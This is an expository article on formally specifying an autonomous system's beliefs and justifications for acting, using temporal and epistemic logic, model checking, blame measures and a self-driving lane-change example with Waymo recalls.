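# Formal specifications of an autonomous system's beliefs and its justifications for acting

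## Formal specifications and systems that decide for themselves

A formal specification is a statement in a mathematical language of what a system must or must not do. Verification means showing, by proof or by exhaustive search, that a system, or a model of it, satisfies its specification. Engineers use mathematics because ordinary rules leave gaps. In *Verifiable Autonomy*, a tutorial on checking robots and pilotless aircraft, Fisher and Dennis quote two rules of the air. Aircraft that approach each other head-on must each turn right, and an aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless it has other instructions. These rules conflict when two aircraft meet head-on near an aerodrome. A human pilot will probably resolve the conflict, but software needs the answer beforehand. Anyone who writes the two rules as formulas will find the conflict on paper.

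An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions while operating, based on what it senses and what its makers gave it. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, gives driverless cars, pilotless aircraft and household robots as examples. Most specifications for such machines concern events in the world, such as a car hitting nothing or a robot reaching the door. In a smaller body of work, specifications also cover what the machine believed when it acted and what grounds it had for acting. This work treats the machine as an agent, a system that people describe as having beliefs and goals and choosing actions based on them.

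### States, runs and temporal formulas

Before anyone can write a formula about a system, they need a description of how the system can behave, usually a set of states joined by transitions. A state gives the value of everything the model tracks at one moment, and a transition is one possible step from a state to the next. A run is a sequence of states that starts from an initial state and follows transitions, and most of the theory assumes that runs are endless.

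The running example is a traffic scenario, slightly simplified from *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (2019), by Damm, Fränzle and colleagues. Car A, which drives itself, is in the right lane of a two-lane highway, heading towards an obstacle in that lane. Car B is approaching fast from behind in the left lane. A's goal is to change lane to get round the obstacle. In a simple model, each state records the two cars' positions and speeds and whether they have collided. Damm and colleagues label each transition with an action by A, one by B and one by the environment, so the same move by A can lead to different states depending on whether B brakes.

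The formulas belong to linear temporal logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic*, Pnueli proposed it in 1977, and it has become the most widely used temporal logic in computer science. It treats time as a sequence of separate instants, one for each state of a run. Two of its operators matter most here:

- □φ ("always φ") is true at a moment if φ holds then and at every later moment of the run.
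- ◇φ ("eventually φ") is true at a moment if φ holds then or at some later moment.

Many authors write G and F for the same operators. With them, two requirements on the lane change come out as

□¬collision

◇(A is in the left lane)

where ¬ means "not". The upper formula is a safety property: nothing bad ever happens. The lower one is a liveness property, which requires that something good happen sooner or later. The operators also nest. *An introduction to model checking* has the example of a lift that must answer every call, which one can write □(call → ◇served): at every moment, if there is a call, then at that moment or a later one the lift serves it.

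Safety and liveness fail in different ways. One collision refutes □¬collision, and a recording that stops at the moment of impact is enough to show it. No recording of finite length refutes ◇(A is in the left lane), because the lane change might still come. A specification normally needs both kinds. If A simply stops short of the obstacle and stays there, and nothing runs into it, it satisfies the safety property perfectly and never gets anywhere. (◇ also sets no deadline. An engineer who wants the lane change within ten seconds has to put the ten seconds into the formula.)

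### Verification by model checking and by proof

There are two main ways to show that a system meets such a formula. In a proof, one describes the system with a formula S and deduces the requirement R from it. In model checking, an algorithm tests R against every reachable state or run of a model or program.

Fisher and Dennis explain model checking with a program of a few lines. The program sets x to 1, 2, 3 or 4 at random. As long as x is not 2, it adds 1 if x is too small and subtracts 1 if x is too large. The requirement is ◇(x = 2). Up to the point where the program stops, there are four possible runs:

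- 2
- 1, 2
- 3, 2
- 4, 3, 2

A model checker searches for a path through the program that violates the requirement. It takes the negation of the requirement, here □(x ≠ 2), and builds an automaton that accepts exactly the paths on which x never becomes 2. It then explores the program and the automaton together. If some path satisfies the negation, the tool reports it as a counterexample, which the engineer can follow to see how the failure happens. Here no such path exists, so the requirement holds.

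A proof of the same fact would reason about the loop itself. Each pass brings x one step closer to 2 and never carries it past 2, so the program must eventually reach 2 from any whole number, not just from the four starting values that the search covered. However, *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes proofs about machines with continuous motion as generally slow to produce and as work for highly skilled users, even with software that automates parts of the job.

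Researchers on autonomous robots have mostly used model checking, which searches through a system's possible behaviours, rather than theorem proving. Luckcuck and colleagues examined 63 papers published between 2007 and 2018. Of these, 33 describe the system as states and transitions, and 27 state the required properties in temporal logic. The survey counts 25 uses of ordinary model checkers, 7 of program model checkers and 3 of theorem provers. Program model checkers run through all the executions of the actual program instead of a model of it, which removes the risk that the two differ. However, Fisher and Dennis report that their own program model checker takes minutes or hours, while checkers that work on models take seconds.

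Either method shows only that a model or program meets the stated property. If the model of the highway lets B brake only gently, a proof of □¬collision does not cover hard braking. Every model of a machine in its surroundings contains such assumptions, and Dennis and colleagues warn that they can be so deeply embedded that even the people who built the model lose sight of them. The surroundings are the hard part to model. Luckcuck and colleagues found that some researchers omit the environment, while others assume that it never changes and that the robot's designers know it in advance.

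How much this matters in practice is unclear. The survey cites a test in which Sotiropoulos and colleagues used a crude simulation of the terrain to reproduce 32 of 33 bugs found in a robot's field trials. Luckcuck and colleagues raise the possibility that crude formal models could do similarly well.

### How an autonomous system is put together

Which part of an autonomous system does what matters both for verifying the system and for describing its beliefs. Usually, sensors send raw signals to perception software, which works out what is around the machine. A decision-maker then chooses what to do, and low-level control turns that decision into steering, braking or motor current. Dennis and colleagues make their main distinction between the decision-maker and the control system. The control system handles fast loops of sensing and reacting, such as holding a set distance. The decision-maker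 picks goals and plans, and in many designs it replaces the human pilot or operator.

Control software works with numbers, such as a position in precise coordinates, but a decision-maker that reasons in logic needs statements that are true or false, such as "the vehicle is close enough to where it should be". Dennis and colleagues use a separate component, which they call an abstraction engine, to translate the numbers into such statements. In car A, the radar measures distances and speeds, and the software has to turn these into either "the left lane is clear" or "the left lane is not clear" before it can decide what to do.

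Driverless cars today still use a version of this layout, though machine learning has made the boundaries between its parts less clear. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the robotaxi company Waymo's account of its own system, describes a component that merges signals over time from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures shapes and distances with laser light. This component outputs explicit objects with attributes, together with embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers with no obvious meaning. Another component combines this output with signals from a slower model that interprets unusual scenes, then predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car. A separate layer checks the proposed paths. Waymo keeps the explicit objects partly because this check depends on them.

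Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes earlier systems that used separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and notice when a light changed, and argues for replacing them with a few large models. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo's competitors increasingly rely on single "end-to-end" systems, in which one model takes in sensor signals and outputs driving commands. Such a system need not represent "the left lane is clear" as a statement anywhere.

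### Where a wrong picture can enter

An autonomous system acts on its picture of the world, and that picture can go wrong at any stage before the decision. Sensors have blind spots and interfere with one another. Perception software can misread a good signal, for instance by mistaking a lorry's shadow for part of the road surface. The step that turns numbers into statements can use the wrong threshold, so that a gap of forty metres counts as "clear" when B is closing too fast for that to be enough. A stored map can be out of date, and a picture that was right can become outdated while the car is still acting on it.

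A mistake in an autonomous system's decision-maker can produce the same behaviour as a mistake in its picture of the world, and three recalls of Waymo's cars in 2026 show how hard the two are to tell apart from outside. In May, Waymo filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, reporting that on faster roads the car might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross. By that description, the car responded wrongly to a picture that was good enough.

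The July notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), is about cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones. It gives the cause as wrong priorities among hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first is a fault in deciding and the second a fault in perceiving, but in either case a bystander would have seen a car going too fast past the cones.

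The third recall, in November, followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the car followed the officer's directions and that something then temporarily obstructed the officer. The car's beliefs about the scene seem to have been correct at first and then become outdated, although the company's one-sentence account allows other explanations.

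### What "no collision" leaves out

Car A's safety property, □¬collision, is a statement about the world and depends only on whether the cars collide. Suppose A moves into the left lane while B is still 200 metres back, and they don't collide. A's radar may have tracked B for several seconds and shown that the gap was ample. Or mud may have covered A's rear sensors, and A moved over without any reading from the left lane.

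In the model, these are the same run, because a state records only positions, speeds and collisions, and these match at every moment. So □¬collision is true of both, and no other formula built from the same terms can distinguish them. The runs also match when the cars collide. Suppose B is fast and close, and A pulls out in front of it, in one case because a faulty radar showed B going at half its real speed, and in the other with the muddy sensors and no reading. The formula is false in both cases, and neither run records the difference in the information A had.

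Damm and colleagues include that difference in their version of the example, in which A's radar and lidar also disagree about how fast B is going. They have A look for a plan that achieves its goals in every situation consistent with its information, and they point out that such a plan can still fail on the real road if A has misperceived something. To express this, a specification needs terms for A's information as well as for the state of the road.

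Two operators supply such terms. Bφ means that the system believes φ, and φ may be false. Kφ means that the system knows φ, and then φ must be true. With the first of them one can write

□(A moves left → B(left lane clear))

which requires that whenever A moves left, it believes the left lane to be clear. (The B in front of the bracket is the operator, not the other car.) The faulty radar can satisfy this formula in a run that ends in a collision. If muddy sensors leave A with no belief either way about the lane, the formula is false even when B is far behind and all goes well. With K in place of B, the lane would have to be clear in fact. Dennis and colleagues make the same kind of change to safety properties in general: where others check □¬bad, they check □B¬bad, which requires the agent to believe at every moment that nothing bad is happening.

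Writing the belief operator B in front of a formula leaves three questions open. Can a specification refer to a system's beliefs precisely enough that there is a definite answer to whether A believed the lane was clear? Can it also refer to the justification for a belief, given that A could believe the lane was clear on no evidence and still satisfy the formula? And can anyone check a working system against such a specification?

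## The argument that judging an action requires the system's beliefs

Most people would call car A's lane change with muddy sensors worse driving than the one on a good radar track, even if neither ends in a collision. The argument for a specification that registers the difference goes like this:

1. An autonomous system chooses its actions by its own picture of the world.
2. That picture can be wrong although nothing is wrong with the choice.
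3. Whether a choice was justified depends on what the chooser had to go on at the time.
4. So a specification for judging a system's choices must mention the system's beliefs.

### The premises

Premise 1 is close to a definition. Fisher and Dennis distinguish automatic machines, which carry out activities their makers fixed in advance, from autonomous ones, which choose what to do based on their beliefs about the current situation. *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (Rakow 2022) explains why an autonomous machine has to rely on beliefs ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"). Its sensor data are incomplete and sometimes contradictory, so it can never be sure what state it is in, and it has to test its options on a model of the world. B's real speed affects A's decision only through A's sensor readings.

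The faulty radar that shows B at half its real speed illustrates premise 2. A concludes that it has time to move over, and it would be right if B were moving at the speed shown. A better decision-maker with the same reading would have done the same. The premise assumes that one can separate the system's beliefs from its decision, which is easy when perception and decision-making are separate components but much harder in an end-to-end system.

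The argument depends mainly on premise 3. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, support it with the example of a doctor whose treatment kills a patient. The treatment caused the death, but if the doctor had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure, perhaps the doctor is not to blame. They define an agent's epistemic state as the set of situations it considers possible before it acts, with a probability for each, and its degree of blame for an outcome as, roughly, its expected degree of responsibility across those situations. In another example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10.

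The same calculation works for the lane change. Suppose A's radar track leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance that B is too close, and that in those cases a collision would depend entirely on A's move. A's degree of blame for moving is then 0.001. If the mud leaves a one-in-five chance, the blame is 0.2. Neither figure depends on whether the cars actually collide. (The probabilities are invented.) Chockler and Halpern point out that their definitions ignore intentions and alternative actions, both of which matter in moral judgement. The definition therefore captures only part of what makes a choice justified, but it is the part premise 3 depends on.

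The conclusion does not follow directly from premise 3, because "what the chooser had to go on" seems to mean evidence rather than belief. A specification could refer only to evidence, for example by allowing A to move left only after three seconds of clean readings from the rear radar. The muddy run would violate that rule. But suppose the readings are clean and show an empty lane, A's software wrongly concludes that the lane is occupied, and A moves left anyway. A satisfies the rule even though it believed the move was dangerous. Judging that choice requires knowing what A believed as well as what its sensors had shown.

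### Grounds and outcomes

A choice can have good or bad grounds and a good or bad outcome, which gives four versions of the lane change.

| | The cars do not collide | The cars collide |
|---|---|---|
| Good grounds | The radar has tracked B for several seconds and shows an ample gap. A moves over and the gap is as shown. | The radar shows the same track, but it has a fault that no self-test reveals. B is going twice as fast as it seems. |
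| Bad grounds | Mud covers the rear sensors and A moves over without a reading. B happens to be 200 metres back. | Mud covers the rear sensors and A moves over without a reading. B is close behind. |

The columns differ in whether □¬collision holds, and the rows differ in how A's choice is judged. The formula and the judgement disagree in the top right and bottom left cells. In the top right, people may condemn a decision that nobody could have improved on with the same information. The bottom left is probably more dangerous to overlook, because no collision exposes the bad choice. A car that changes lane blind on a quiet road will almost always avoid a collision, so its record will look excellent until another car is in the lane.

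A formula about belief can also fail to separate the rows. If A's software treats a missing reading as "nothing there", A believes the left lane is clear even when mud blocks the reading, so the lane-change formula, □(A moves left → B(left lane clear)), can hold in all four cells.

### From □¬bad to □B¬bad

Dennis and colleagues argue that the most crucial thing to verify about a complex decision-maker is that it never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. They therefore adopt □B¬bad for safety and likewise replace ◇good with ◇B good for liveness. Their motive is partly practical, since a property of the agent's beliefs and decisions can be checked without a model of the real world. However, the guarantee covers only the agent's decisions, not their effects. Fisher and Dennis say in their tutorial that they can prove that a robot never intends to harm anyone and always tries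 to be safe, but that they cannot prove it is safe.

Dennis and colleagues describe □B¬bad as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", but those words describe □¬B bad, where the "not" comes before the belief. The two formulas differ when the agent has no belief either way. Suppose "bad" means that car A and another car are about to collide, and mud covers all the sensors that could detect this. A then believes neither that a collision is coming nor that no collision is coming, so ¬B bad is true and B¬bad is false. This means □¬B bad allows a car to drive without checking for collisions, which □B¬bad rules out. As long as an agent never believes both a statement and its negation, □B¬bad implies □¬B bad but is not implied by it, so the formula described in words is the weaker requirement.

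If the problem is a sensor stuck on "clear" instead of mud, and A has no other source of information about nearby cars, then A always believes that no collision is coming. Both formulas are then true in every run, including those in which A drives into the side of B.

Both formulas can also fail when A has done nothing wrong. If B swerves at A and A's sensors pick this up, A correctly believes that a collision is coming, which violates □B¬bad and □¬B bad alike. The car with the stuck sensor would have passed. What Dennis and colleagues say about deliberate choices suggests a formula that fits their purpose better:

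□¬(A chooses α ∧ B(α is unsafe))

where α is any action open to A. B's swerve does not violate this, because A did not choose it. A car with no opinion still gets through, and to stop it one has to require B(α is safe) whenever A chooses α, which is the pattern of the lane-change formula. (Dennis and colleagues also mention B□¬bad, for agents that can hold beliefs about the future. That is a single belief, held now, that nothing bad will ever happen, and the agent could drop it a moment later.)

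### The knowledge of preconditions

A separate argument reaches a similar conclusion from an ordinary specification about the world, without appealing to blame or justification. If a rule allows an action only when φ holds, then a system that always obeys the rule must know φ whenever it takes the action. Moses (2016) calls this the knowledge of preconditions principle in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*.

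His example is a cash machine that may pay out only to customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has enough, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank and turns her away. The rule concerned only her balance, but a machine that paid customers without knowing their balances would eventually pay someone who had no money.

The proof needs a definition of knowledge. A's local state is all the information that A can use in deciding what to do, such as its memory and its current readings. A knows φ at a moment if φ holds at every moment, in any possible run of the system, at which A's local state is the same. Moses also assumes that the local state settles whether A acts, which is true of a program that involves no chance and can act at every step. Take the rule that A moves left only when the left lane is clear:

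- Suppose that at some moment A moves left without knowing that the lane is clear.
- By the definition of knowledge, there is a possible moment at which A's local state is the same and the lane is not clear.
- The local state settles what A does, so A moves left at that moment too.
- There A breaks the rule.

A car that obeys the rule in every possible run therefore moves left only when it knows that the lane is clear. The proof does not depend on any property of cars, and Moses also applies the principle to a jellyfish that must never sting its own flesh.

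A sceptic could use this theorem to argue that the K is redundant. Whatever A knows is true, so a car that moves left only when it knows the lane is clear also moves left only when the lane is clear. Together with the theorem, this means that exactly the same systems satisfy the rule with K and the rule without it. Moses answers that the K shows engineers what they have to build. They must get the required knowledge to the part of the system that acts, and make sure that this part can detect that it has the knowledge, even if they have never thought about their design in terms of knowledge.

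Moreover, the two rules match only for systems that never break them. If the model contains even one run in which the radar shows "clear" and the lane is occupied, A can never know from that reading that the lane is clear. If it has no better source, it can obey the rule only by never changing lane. Requiring knowledge is therefore too strict for most machines with sensors. *The Use of Knowledge Preconditions in Language Processing*, which deals with collaborating agents, expresses such preconditions as beliefs because the agent may be wrong.

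Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, relax the rule instead, so that φ must hold with at least a certain probability when the agent acts. In their example, Alice and Bob should fire together, and the specification requires a probability of at least 0.95 that both are firing when Alice fires. Each message has a 0.1 chance of getting lost. Alice sends Bob two messages and later fires whatever happens. If at least one message arrives, Bob answers "yes" and fires. Otherwise he answers "no" and does not fire. They fire together 99 per cent of the time, so the protocol meets its specification. Yet there is a 0.009 probability that both of Alice's messages get lost and Bob's "no" reaches her. In that case she fires even though she is certain that he will not.

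Zamir and Moses prove that such cases must be rare. Under an independence condition that holds in most practical cases, the agent's average degree of belief in φ when it acts equals the probability that φ holds when it acts. In the example, Alice's degree of belief that Bob is firing is 1 after a "yes", 0.99 if his answer gets lost and 0 after a "no", and these average 0.99 when weighted by their probabilities. So if φ holds with probability 1 − ε² when the agent acts, its degree of belief is at least 1 − ε in at least a fraction 1 − ε of the runs in which it acts. For example, if a car's lane changes go well 99 times in 100, then in at least nine out of ten the car's degree of belief that the change will go well is at least 0.9, though the rest can include changes it was sure would fail.

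### Whether outcomes are enough

The simplest objection is that people on the road care about collisions, so a specification should rule out collisions without referring to the car's beliefs. Much current work takes this approach. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats an agent's perception of the world as part of its state, but still expresses safety as an outcome, requiring that an autonomous car never collide with anything.

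The objection is largely right when the question is whether to let a car onto the road, because a pedestrian gains nothing from the car's good reasons. But nobody can guarantee the outcome without a model of the surroundings. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) lists uncertainty due to limited knowledge as a major obstacle and finds it unclear how to verify that such a model is correct. A statistical target is easier to meet, but Alice's protocol shows that a system can meet one and still make individual choices that it has every reason to think are bad.

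After an accident the question is a different one, and there outcomes alone do not get very far. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, have taken them about as far as anyone. They want to tell from a car's behaviour whether it hit a pedestrian on purpose. They model the street as a set of states in which each action leads to others with known probabilities, and a model checker computes three probabilities of a collision: P for the car's actual way of driving, and P_max and P_min for the ways of driving that make a collision most and least likely, leaving out unreasonably slow ones. They then calculate

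ρ = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

If ρ is near 1, the car drove almost as if it were trying to hit the pedestrian. The difference P_max − P_min, which they call the scope of agency, measures how much the car's driving could change the chance of hitting the pedestrian. They find evidence of intention only if ρ is at least 0.75 and the scope is at least 0.5, both averaged over the run.

In their test case, a truck blocks the view and part of the road is slippery. The original run gives ρ = 0.73 but a scope of only 0.18, so there is no verdict. They then vary the slipperiness, the pedestrian's caution and the truck. Across 21 scenarios, ρ averages 0.84 and the scope 0.50, which counts as evidence that the car meant to hit the pedestrian. In a comparison using the same scene, three driving programs scored 0.86, 0.53 and 0.14, and the one that scored 0.53 received no verdict even after 100 scenarios.

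Cano Córdoba and colleagues call the lack of knowledge about the agent's beliefs an intrinsic limitation of this approach. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which presents the method again, illustrates the problem with a car whose perception confuses the numbers 30 and 80 on speed signs. In a 30 zone the car accelerates to 80, as a car built to cause harm might, so the method may classify the faulty car as acting intentionally. An investigator who knew the car believed the limit was 80 would not make that mistake.

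### Whether machines have beliefs

Another objection is that "the car believed" is a figure of speech, and that a specification should not depend on one. The philosopher John Searle mocked such talk in a story that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints. He asked John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy said it had three: it's too hot in here, it's too cold in here, and it's just right.

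McCarthy's published view is more careful than the joke. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he concedes that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and admits that he includes the example partly as a provocation. He holds that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine.

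McCarthy then takes the hardest case for his view, a program whose complete text is available. In principle, one could predict everything it does by simulating it, but its state at a given moment is usually hidden, the simulation might be a billion times too slow, and no finite number of simulations yields a general statement about its behaviour. Beliefs also help with repairs, because a person can often diagnose a fault as a false belief before looking in the code for its cause. McCarthy gives an example from his own house, where it had become too hot upstairs. He considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken; a controller had tried to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. Asking about beliefs helped him distinguish the possible faults,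 and it would do the same for a car that sped past a row of cones.

According to McCarthy, a good ascription of beliefs to a machine makes them reasonably consistent, has them change sensibly with new observations, and explains the machine's behaviour as doing what it believes will achieve its goals. It also includes no more beliefs than necessary, so stones have none. He adds that it is hard to ascribe beliefs to cars, which was a reasonable view of the cars of 1979.

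Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, goes further and explains what it is to have a belief. One can predict a thing's behavior from its physical make-up or from what its makers designed it to do. One can also take what Dennett calls the intentional stance: treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that anything whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and in detail is a believer in the full sense, and that whether the strategy works is an objective fact, even though anyone is free to adopt the stance or not.

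An obvious objection is that this makes everything a believer, since even a lectern behaves exactly like something that wants to stay where it is. Dennett answers that the stance adds nothing for a lectern, because everybody already knew what it would do. His thermostat does have something like beliefs, but they have hardly any content. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment, so little about it makes its states concern heat. The more ways a device has of sensing the world and acting on it, the harder it is to find another setting in which it would work, and the more specific its beliefs are. By this measure, there is much more reason to attribute beliefs about the left lane to a car with radar, cameras and a map than to attribute beliefs about the room to a thermostat.

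Two features of Dennett's account make it hard to put B into a specification. First, he accepts that there may be no fact about exactly what a system believes when it malfunctions or seems to contradict itself, and investigators are most likely to be looking at those cases. Second, on his account, people ascribe the beliefs a system ought to have and explain false ones as exceptions. Someone who wants to find out whether a car believed something on poor grounds cannot start by assuming that it believed what its evidence supported. In an Alignment Forum discussion, *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter*, one contributor accepts the stance as an account of how humans think about agency, but argues that claims about the risks of AI need something more, such as details of the mechanism. Claims about what a car will do on roads where nobody has watched it seem to need this too.

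McCarthy's *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) argues that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that they lose that meaning when someone demands a verdict for every possible state of the world. So one first fixes the theory, which for a machine of known structure means writing a rule that determines, for each state s and sentence p, whether the machine in state s believes p. Whether A believed that the lane was clear then has a definite answer, even if "belief" is a metaphor, though people can still argue about whether the rule is a good one. For a program that keeps its beliefs in a list, the natural rule is that it believes whatever is on the list.

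### Bad perception and the people behind it

The stuck sensor suggests the most serious objection to the proposal. If a system only has to act well given its beliefs, it can meet the standard despite bad perception. Bad perception may even make the standard easier to meet, since a manufacturer could satisfy □¬B bad by fitting worse sensors.

This is a good objection to using □B¬bad as the whole specification, but it doesn't show that beliefs are irrelevant. People meet the same problem when they judge one another, and they still consider what the person believed. Chockler and Halpern note that in legal arguments, what the doctor knew may matter less than what the doctor should have known. Their definition allows blame to be calculated from either the epistemic state the agent had or the one it should have had. For car A, this means adding a second requirement, on how the car forms its beliefs.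 A driver's duty to check the mirrors is a requirement of this kind.

Rakow's version of that second requirement allows the beliefs to be false. In her example, a car has to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. It can turn safely if the oncoming car is fast, but must drive straight on if the oncoming car is slow. Its distance sensor is broken, so it judges speed by colour, taking red cars to be fast and blue ones to be slow. From a distance, its camera swaps the two colours. The car therefore starts with a false belief, but after moving forward one step it sees the right colour and corrects the belief before it has to decide. Rakow judges a way of forming beliefs by whether a system that acts on them achieves its goals in the designers' model of the world, and the car's way passes. This test again assumes that the designers' model is right, an assumption Dennis and colleagues had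 hoped to avoid.

Others object that a car is the wrong thing to judge, because nobody can punish it and, if anyone has to justify the lane change, its designers do. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a paper on traffic rules for autonomous vehicles, points out that the general rules of behaviour have to be settled when the vehicle is built, since no human makes decisions during the drive, and that liability complicates the matter further.

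Even someone who accepts all of this still needs to know the car's beliefs. Cano Córdoba and colleagues think it plausible that the makers of a machine that harms intentionally should answer to a higher standard than those whose machine harms through negligence or by accident. Applying such a standard requires finding out which kind of machine it was. If A pulled out because it believed that the lane was clear, investigators would question whoever built the radar and the perception software. If it believed that the lane was occupied and pulled out anyway, they would question whoever wrote the decision-making software.

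## What it means to say that a system believes something

The lane-change formula, □(A moves left → B(left lane clear)), has no definite truth value until someone defines B. Most logics of belief build on the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's idea that a system believes whatever is true in every situation that fits its information. There are usually several such situations, and each is called a possible world, a complete way things could be.

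### Possible worlds

The standard definition, as van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015) give it in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, needs a model with three parts:

- a set of situations
- a record of which basic statements are true in each situation
- for each situation, the system's possible worlds there, which are the situations it would not have ruled out

Bφ is true in a situation if φ is true in every world that the system considers possible in that situation. Kφ is defined the same way, except that logicians put different conditions on the possible worlds.

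Suppose a model has two situations, one in which the left lane is clear and one in which it is occupied. If mud covers A's sensors, A rules out neither situation. It believes that the lane is either clear or not clear, but it doesn't believe that the lane is clear, and it doesn't believe that the lane is not clear. If the radar is stuck on "clear", A rules out the occupied situation whichever situation it is in. When the lane is occupied, B(left lane clear) is then true but "left lane clear" is false, so A has a mistaken belief.

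Situations can also differ in what other agents believe. In an example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, Bob is running late for a job interview with Alice and leaves a message asking a friend to tell her. He doesn't know whether the message got through, so his possible worlds include one in which Alice knows he is late and one in which she doesn't, although he is late in both. A car needs two such worlds if it cannot tell whether the driver behind has noticed its indicator.

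### The axioms for belief and knowledge

The definition alone guarantees axiom K in the table below, along with a rule that the system believes every logical truth. Each of the other axioms adds a condition on the possible worlds. (The K that names the axiom has nothing to do with the knowledge operator.)

| Axiom | Formula | In words | Belief (KD45) | Knowledge (S5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ) | A system that believes φ, and believes that φ implies ψ, also believes ψ. | yes | yes |
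| D | Bφ → ¬B¬φ | It never believes both a statement and its negation. | yes | yes, because of T |
| T | Kφ → φ | What it knows is true. | no | yes |
| 4 | Bφ → BBφ | If it believes φ, it believes that it believes φ. | yes | yes |
| 5 | ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ | If it does not believe φ, it believes that it does not. | yes | yes |

Formulas about knowledge use the operator K in place of B. The usual logic of belief, KD45, is named after its axioms. The usual logic of knowledge, S5, has axiom T in place of D.

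Axiom D means that the system has at least one possible world, and T means that the actual situation is always one of the system's possible worlds. Axioms 4 and 5 together mean that the system would have the same possible worlds in each of its possible worlds as it has in the actual situation. A single system that satisfies KD45 therefore has a fixed, non-empty set of possible worlds. Unlike in S5, this set may leave out the actual situation, as A's does when its radar is stuck.

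Van Ditmarsch and colleagues call all these axioms idealisations and consider axiom 5 the most debatable. For example, someone who has never heard of Moore's paradox does not know what it is, but probably does not know that they don't know. Similarly, a car whose software has no category for motorcycles does not believe that a motorcycle is behind it, and does not believe that it lacks this belief.

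Moore's paradox concerns sentences such as "car B is braking, but I don't believe that it is". This sentence can be true, but *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) shows that no system that satisfies KD45 can believe it. The system would have to believe that car B is braking and so, by axiom 4, believe that it believes this, while also believing that it doesn't. The system can still believe that it has missed a fact, as long as the belief doesn't specify which fact. For example, it can believe that either car B is braking or a lorry is merging, and that it doesn't believe whichever of these is true.

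The axioms cause more serious trouble for a system that can form sentences that refer to themselves, such as "if I believe this sentence, then φ". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that KD45 meets the conditions for Löb's theorem once such sentences are available. By that theorem, a logic that proves Bφ → φ also proves φ. Axiom D amounts to Bφ → φ when φ is a contradiction, so the logic would prove a contradiction. This problem does not affect formulas about lanes and gaps, because they do not refer to themselves.

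### How every belief can turn into knowledge

A specification may need both operators, for example to say that A believed the lane was clear but did not know it. It then needs axioms that connect them, and two look harmless:

Kφ → Bφ

Bφ → BKφ

Under the axiom Kφ → Bφ, a system believes whatever it knows. The axiom Bφ → BKφ fits a strong kind of belief, which *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (2016) describes as subjective certainty. If A is certain that the lane is clear, then A believes that it knows this. But if knowledge satisfies S5 and belief satisfies KD45, the two axioms together imply that A knows everything it believes. Halpern, in *Should Knowledge Entail Belief?* (1996), traces this problem to Wolfgang Lenzen. To derive this result, suppose that A believes φ but does not know φ.

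1. By axiom 5 for knowledge, A knows that it does not know φ: K¬Kφ.
2. Whatever A knows, it believes: B¬Kφ.
3. Since A believes φ, it believes that it knows φ: BKφ.
4. A now believes both Kφ and its negation, which axiom D forbids.

So A cannot believe φ without knowing it, and since knowledge is always true, A has no false beliefs. No model of this logic contains a car that wrongly believes the lane is clear. An engineer could use this logic to prove that A never moves into an occupied lane while believing it to be clear, but the proof would hold only because the axioms rule out the false beliefs that a faulty radar could cause.

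*Doxastic Arrogance Paradox* (Wiśniewski, 2025) cites van der Hoek's result that deriving the collapse of belief into knowledge requires all four assumptions: axiom 5 for knowledge, axiom D for belief and the two connecting axioms. If any one is dropped, belief and knowledge differ in some models. D is hard to give up, since a system with contradictory beliefs would believe everything, so in practice one of the other three has to be dropped.

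The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gives up axiom 5 for knowledge. *Stalnaker's Epistemic Logic in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) formalises his logic in proof-checking software and lists his axioms, which include both connecting axioms. In his logic, believing φ is the same as not knowing that one does not know φ. This describes an undetected fault quite well. A does not know that the lane is clear, because it isn't, but A has no sign that it lacks this knowledge.

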